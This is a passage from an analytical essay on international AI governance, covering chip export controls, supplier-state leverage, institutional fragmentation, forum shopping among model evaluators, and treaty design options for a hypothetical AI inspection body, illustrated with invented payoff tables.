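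Chip controls therefore limit who leads more than they prevent a particular capability from spreading. If the danger comes mainly from the newest models, controls remain useful because those models still require huge numbers of chips. If the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, controls only delay its spread. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train models across scattered sites.

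### Developers and supplier states

Dependence on chips also affects what developers can threaten to do. A company trying to escape the Inspectorate by training in a non-member country would need to get its chips there. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers at higher risk of diverting them. It exempts chips bound for companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements. An American developer can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Singaporean competitor can, but only while it stays on good terms with the American government.

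Singapore's inclusion in the licence requirement is also a warning to other governments. On 15 November, Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration with other participants in Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain coalition. Washington announced the requirement the next day. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that it took effect without the usual notice and comment period. If coalition membership does not secure access to chips, supplier states will find it harder to persuade other governments that joining a safety body would.

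Countries that make essential parts of the AI supply chain have more influence than their own AI companies would give them, but each also depends on other countries.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | What others could withhold from it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines | American light sources, German optics, Chinese minerals |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American permits for its factories in China |
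| Japan | Chipmaking chemicals, older lithography machines | Chinese rare earths |
| Taiwan | Most advanced AI chips | Dutch machines, American chip designs and military support |

The Netherlands has come under pressure from both the United States and China. In 2023, after talks with Washington, it began to require export licences for some of ASML's immersion lithography machines, and Japan introduced similar controls on chipmaking equipment. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control over important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Although Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, European carmakers began to run short of them within weeks. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

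Some chokepoints are weaker than they look. In 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three materials that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers soon found other sources of hydrogen fluoride, which they use for etching, but remained more dependent on Japan for the light-sensitive chemicals used in the most advanced lithography. The two countries settled the dispute in 2023.

The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could support a safety body by making their exports conditional on inspections. Any country that wanted to make advanced chips would then have to take the inspections seriously. However, the three countries' companies would lose sales, and buyers would have another reason to develop their own machines. The three would also find it hard to maintain a joint threat, because China or the United States could offer one of them better terms to drop out.

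Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it is not a UN member and could not join an ordinary UN treaty. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial precedent. Taiwan follows the protocol's limits without being a party, and the text allows trade with a non-party state that the parties judge to be in full compliance. An agreement on chips could include a similar clause, although China would probably object to wording that treated Taiwan as a state.

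## What competing bodies do to safety, and how design can limit the damage

Since trade penalties don't stop governments from making rules elsewhere, the founders of an AI body should expect rivals. Scholars call the spread of one issue across several institutions *fragmentation*. They disagree about who gains from it and whether it weakens the rules.

### Who gains when institutions multiply

In *The Empire's New Clothes*, Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue that fragmentation helps powerful states stay dominant, and that these states partly intend it. Weaker states are numerous and want different things, so they need to trade votes across issues (logrolling). Suppose one small state cares most about chips and another about accident warnings. In an organization that handles both, each can vote for the other's proposal. If separate bodies handle them, the two states may have nothing to trade.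 A powerful state can also threaten to move an issue to another body, which few weak states can do.

Benvenisti and Downs list four strategies that powerful states use, particularly the United States:

- They prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones.
- They negotiate at one-off or infrequent conferences.
- They give international officials and judges little independent authority.
- They change venue when the present one becomes too responsive to weaker states.

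AI diplomacy resembles this list in several ways. The US–China talks are narrow, the AI summits move from host to host, and the UN's scientific panel has no power to regulate. But the same pattern could arise without a strategy. Benvenisti and Downs accept that the narrow design of the institutions founded around the Second World War was mostly an accident of history. And China, though a powerful state, founded WAICO with a permanent headquarters and a broad remit.

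Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, defend overlapping institutions as better than a weak universal treaty that is difficult to change, which is the likely result if governments will not agree to a stronger comprehensive regime. They accept that a comprehensive regime would probably be better still if it were legitimate, effective and adaptable. The UN climate convention went for years without formal voting procedures because adopting them required unanimity, and oil exporters refused. Kazakhstan tried unsuccessfully for more than a decade to change its status under the Kyoto Protocol so that it could take part in carbon markets.

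In a regime complex, different coalitions can adopt different rules, and governments can try several approaches when nobody knows which will work. Keohane and Victor defend this arrangement on the condition that the institutions are compatible, accountable, effective and politically durable, with clear rules that fit the science. Today's AI bodies would do badly on clarity, since governments have not agreed on what counts as an incident. The bodies have conflicted little so far, mainly because few of their rules are binding.

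Both arguments can be true, because one is about who holds power and the other is about whether governments achieve anything. A small state could believe both and still have to choose between a weak universal body and a strong club that excludes it.

The climate comparison fits AI poorly in one respect. Emissions add up, so a country that cuts more can partly make up for one that cuts less. If a single dangerous model can harm people everywhere, strict tests in nine countries do not make up for lax tests in a tenth. Experimenting with lenient rules is therefore riskier for the most dangerous models than for emissions, but may be harmless for matters such as labelling AI-generated pictures.

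### One AI body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other institutions to compare a central AI body with many separate ones.

| Consideration | What it favours | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | A central body | Negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the WTO |
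| Cost of taking part | A central body | Hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own meetings and reports |
| Speed | Many bodies | Tariff talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, and 91 months among 125 parties from 1986 |
| Ability to adapt | Many bodies | The International Labour Organization struggled to reform in the 1990s |
| Strict rules with wide membership | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
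| Forum shopping | Depends on the case | Campaigners left a stalled forum and obtained a landmine ban |
| Coordination | Depends on the design | Separate trade agreements merged into the WTO, but only after decades |

Comparing the trade talks overstates the effect of the number of participants, because the later round also covered services and intellectual property. Capture is hard to place in the table because both structures are open to it. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, while a scattered system favours whoever can afford to send people to every meeting.

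Cihon and colleagues prefer a well-designed central body to fragmentation, but think a badly designed one could be worse because it would block better efforts. They recommend monitoring existing institutions for conflict, coordination and gaps. Researchers could survey officials, map which bodies cite one another and use software to look for contradictions between their texts. Cihon and colleagues suggest that the OECD's AI observatory or the UN System Chief Executives Board could review the results. The board looks less promising now that it is on the US government's list of bodies to leave.

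In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) prefer to strengthen existing institutions. They would align the institutions' goals, improve how they exchange information and create ways to settle conflicts, adding new bodies mainly to fill gaps. The OECD could supply expert advice for now. The G20 could assign it particular projects, as it has for international tax, so that governments outside the OECD would accept the results.

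Their case against an "IAEA for AI" is only partly convincing. They are probably right that such an agency would need unprecedented access to private companies. Their claim that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear materials is hard to reconcile with the concentration of advanced chipmaking in a few companies. They also point out that the IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantive powers only after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, but that history could equally support founding a weak AI agency now and strengthening it later.

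Existing institutions also have limits that coordination will not fix. Roberts and colleagues report that by March 2023, fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO to implement it. The OECD would also be an awkward coordinator for WAICO, because no OECD member was among WAICO's first signatories.

### Three routes to harm

Having more evaluators improves safety if a developer has to satisfy all of them, but can reduce it if the developer may choose the most lenient. Suppose one testing laboratory catches a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. A developer that needs only one approval can go to the second, so the chance of detection is 60 per cent. If it needs both approvals and the laboratories err independently, the chance is 1 − (0.1 × 0.4), or 96 per cent.

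Roberts and colleagues note that at least four international organizations write AI standards, which allows companies to shop among them. Cihon and colleagues observed that leading AI companies joined the OECD's expert group but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. Developers therefore have a choice and may use it, but this evidence does not show that any developer has released a model that a stricter evaluator would have stopped. The harm is only inferred for AI, but it is better documented for medical devices. In 2012 British journalists invented an artificial hip with the faults of a recalled design and found a European certifier willing to approve it.

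Incident reports can also stay within one group. California and EU law may require a developer to report the same accident to both California's emergency services office and the European Commission, but neither law obliges the recipient to warn Australia or China. In 2024, Roberts and colleagues saw signs of two separate ecosystems. China was outside the Global Partnership on AI, and no Chinese company belonged to the Partnership on AI, a forum for companies and civil society.

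The separate channels exist, but the harm is again inferred, partly because outsiders would rarely learn that a useful warning had failed to arrive. Five groups would need ten agreements to exchange reports in pairs, but only five if each sent its reports to a common office in a common format.

A third danger is that each group delays a costly rule until the other adopts it. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries to cut emissions without new commitments from developing ones. The nearest parallel in AI is Dario Amodei's argument against American companies slowing down alone. This effect is also an inference, because his argument is one executive's view and doesn't show that a group has postponed a rule.

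Fragmentation may not be the main cause of such delays either. The Senate objected to terms being negotiated in a single, nearly universal forum. An AI body that included both the United States and China could stall for the same reason. Cihon and colleagues warn that centralization may be the wrong solution to a geopolitical problem.

### Three routes to benefit

Separate bodies can experiment and copy what works. In the late 1990s, the World Bank set up a fund to invest in early carbon projects under the Kyoto Protocol. According to Keohane and Victor, the fund's experience helped governments write the rules for a much larger scheme and probably improved the later projects. In the United States, Illinois followed California's approach to AI regulation and added independent verification, but nobody has yet shown that the extra rule makes models safer.

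A second body can act when the first one fails. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, the second to crash in five months, American regulators at first let the model keep flying. China grounded it the next day and European regulators the day after that, both before the Americans did. But foreign regulators had relied heavily on the original American approval, so the case also shows the risk of accepting another country's tests.

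The International AI Safety Report is an example of backup in AI, since it covers the capabilities of advanced models, which negotiators removed from the mandate of the UN's panel. The example is modest because the report only informs governments. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) analyses 1,041 policy documents from bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the African Union, and concludes more broadly that if geopolitics blocks one path to cooperation, others stay open. But documents that share priorities do not show that one body can do another's work in an emergency.

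The history of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) supports both sides of the dispute. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace the ozone-depleting chemicals it banned with HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues present this as a failure of separate institutions to coordinate. But when the climate talks made little progress, some governments turned to the protocol instead, and in 2016 its members agreed to reduce HFCs.

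Competition can also pressure an unresponsive incumbent, as the European court's rulings pressured the Security Council over its sanctions list. The AI example is autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed since 2014 under a UN weapons convention in Geneva. Cihon and colleagues report that frustrated campaigners threatened to take the issue elsewhere. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations on these weapons in New York. It is hard to establish whether this additional forum has had any effect on the Geneva talks.

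### What a treaty's designers can adjust

Founders can change a body's design to reduce the demand for rivals. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, describe five features that they can vary: membership, scope, centralization, control and flexibility. The right choice depends on four aspects of the problem:

- how hard it is to divide the benefits
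- how many actors there are, and how unequal
- how strong the temptation to cheat is
- how much uncertainty there is

Members of an AI body would be strongly tempted to cheat and would face great uncertainty. According to rational design theory, the temptation to cheat favours restricted membership and central checks, while uncertainty favours flexible rules. But flexible rules also give members more excuses for cheating. The design options below all involve trade-offs of this kind.

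| Lever | Grievance it answers | Cost in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Membership tests, such as a working national regulator | Rules are too weak | May exclude the states that most need inspection |
| Voting weights | Votes are unfair | May let hosts of frontier developers block stricter rules |
| Entry-into-force thresholds | Rules are too strict if rivals stay out | No binding rules until enough states ratify |
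| Escape clauses | Rules are too strict in a crisis | Some runs go ahead without inspection |
| Short withdrawal notice | Intrusion on sovereignty | A state can leave before inspectors act |
| Aid and technology access | Unequal access | More places can train capable models |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Intrusion, disclosure and delay | Protection falls to the level of the weakest tester |

**Voting weights.** Allocating votes by computing power would give the United States about three quarters of them, while giving each state one vote would count a country with no AI industry as much as one whose companies the rules control. Under the Montreal Protocol, if consensus fails, members can tighten limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the change binds all members without fresh ratification. The Inspectorate could similarly require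 separate majorities of states that host frontier developers and states that don't. The hosts could then block a stricter threshold, but they could not repeal the existing one alone.

**Entry into force.** A ratification threshold reassures a government that it won't have to obey a burdensome rule while its competitors ignore it. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrialized ones responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused, Russia's ratification became indispensable, and the treaty took effect more than seven years after its adoption. The problem is worse for AI. If the United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, it can block any treaty that requires members to host more than 25 per cent. Founders could reduce the damage by starting incident reporting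 at once and applying the threshold only to licensing.

**Escape clauses.** A clause that lets members suspend a rule temporarily can keep them in a treaty, but what they must give up to use it has to be set at the right level. In the payoff example, the burdens of staying in the Inspectorate reduce Country A's payoff by 7. Suppose waiting for inspectors accounts for 3 of this in a normal year, but a crisis raises that 3 to 15 one year in five. Staying is then worth 3 in four years and −9 in the fifth, an average of 0.6. Leaving is worth 2, so Country A leaves.

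Suppose Country A can now skip inspection for a fee of 4. It still complies in normal years, because waiting lowers its payoff by only 3. In a crisis it pays the fee and gets 2, which raises its average to 2.8, so it stays. It would skip inspection every year if the fee were below 3, and it would leave anyway if the fee were above 8.

The WTO's rules allow temporary tariffs in a similar way, and may entitle affected countries to compensation. But unlike a tariff, a model can't be withdrawn once people have copied its weights. An AI escape clause should therefore cover the start of training but not the model's release. Even then, developers would skip inspection when they were most rushed.

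**Withdrawal notice.** A short notice period reassures governments that worry about sovereignty, but a state could finish an unapproved training run within it. A very long one would discourage states from joining. A treaty could instead keep its duties in force for anything begun during membership. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in March 2019. In March 2025 its police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on the court's warrant, over killings alleged to have taken place while the country was a member. The Inspectorate could similarly claim the right to inspect any run that began before a withdrawal took effect, although it would depend on the departing government to let inspectors in.

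**Aid and access.** *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes "Chips for Peace", a proposal for a club of states that would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to states that stay out. Hatz notes that such clubs can deepen the division between rich and poor countries. Generous sharing would reduce that danger, but chips supplied to run a hospital's software could also train a new model. Renting out computing time is safer than shipping chips, because the operator can measure each user's consumption and cut off access.

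**Mutual recognition.** A government that accepts another's test results spares developers a second inspection and exposes their secrets to fewer people. Turbov supports the wider principle of "functional equivalence", under which governments accept different methods that achieve the same result. But it is hard to know when two methods do so. Roberts and colleagues give the example of fairness, which every G20 member supports. They say the EU applies the principle by banning facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognize ethnicity.

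Safety tests have a technical version of the same problem, because small changes in a test's wording can significantly affect a model's score, as Scholefield and colleagues report. Before recognizing one another's results, members could send each testing laboratory the same set of models, some with hidden dangerous abilities, and suspend laboratories that missed too many of those abilities. They could also recognize one another's refusals but not approvals. A developer would then gain nothing by finding a lenient tester, but one hostile government could block a competitor's model everywhere unless the treaty allowed an appeal.

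### Redesigning the Inspectorate for two objectors

Suppose Country A now objects to the Inspectorate because foreign inspectors might learn its developers' trade secrets. Country E, which has no frontier developers, objects because it would have to help pay for inspections while its own researchers lack computing power.

For Country A, the Inspectorate could test models inside the developer's building, on machines with no outside connection. Inspectors would take away only the results and could not work for a competitor for two years. This would limit what they learned, but trust would still be necessary. Hatz cites research on nuclear safety cooperation that found help with complex technologies requires considerable trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

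The Inspectorate could offer Country E paid training for its testers and time on a shared computing pool. A pool equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100 chips would be useful for research and local services, but would take more than ten years to complete a training run at the Inspectorate's threshold. The Inspectorate would have to review the pool's size as algorithms improved.

The invented payoffs below compare membership with staying outside, which is worth 0 to each country.

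| Design | Country A | Country E |
|---|---|---|
| Original treaty | −1 | −1 |
| Confidential testing only | 2 | −1.5 |
| Training and computing pool only | −2 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Confidential testing raises Country A's payoff by 3 but lowers Country E's by 0.5, because Country E's officials learn less about how advanced models work. The pool and training raise Country E's payoff by 2.5 but lower Country A's by 1, because Country A pays for much of the computing and may be helping future competitors. Either concession alone leaves one of them better off outside, so both join only if they get the two together.

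The package reduces safety because inspectors who cannot take data home will find it harder to check one another's work. The treaty should therefore require two teams from different countries to approve each model.

Benvenisti and Downs's point about logrolling applies here because the two countries can make this trade only if one negotiation covers both subjects. If one body handled testing and another handled access to computing, Country E would have no reason to accept confidentiality in the first, and Country A would have no reason to pay in the second. Creating a separate body for each grievance could therefore leave both unresolved.

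The order of the concessions also matters. Confidential testing could begin within weeks, while a data centre might take years, and Country A could lose interest in paying once its secrets were safe. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, had a similar weakness. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, and the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. To avoid asking Country E for that kind of trust, the Inspectorate could use money Country A has paid in advance to rent computing time from existing data centres, and open the pool on the day confidential testing begins.
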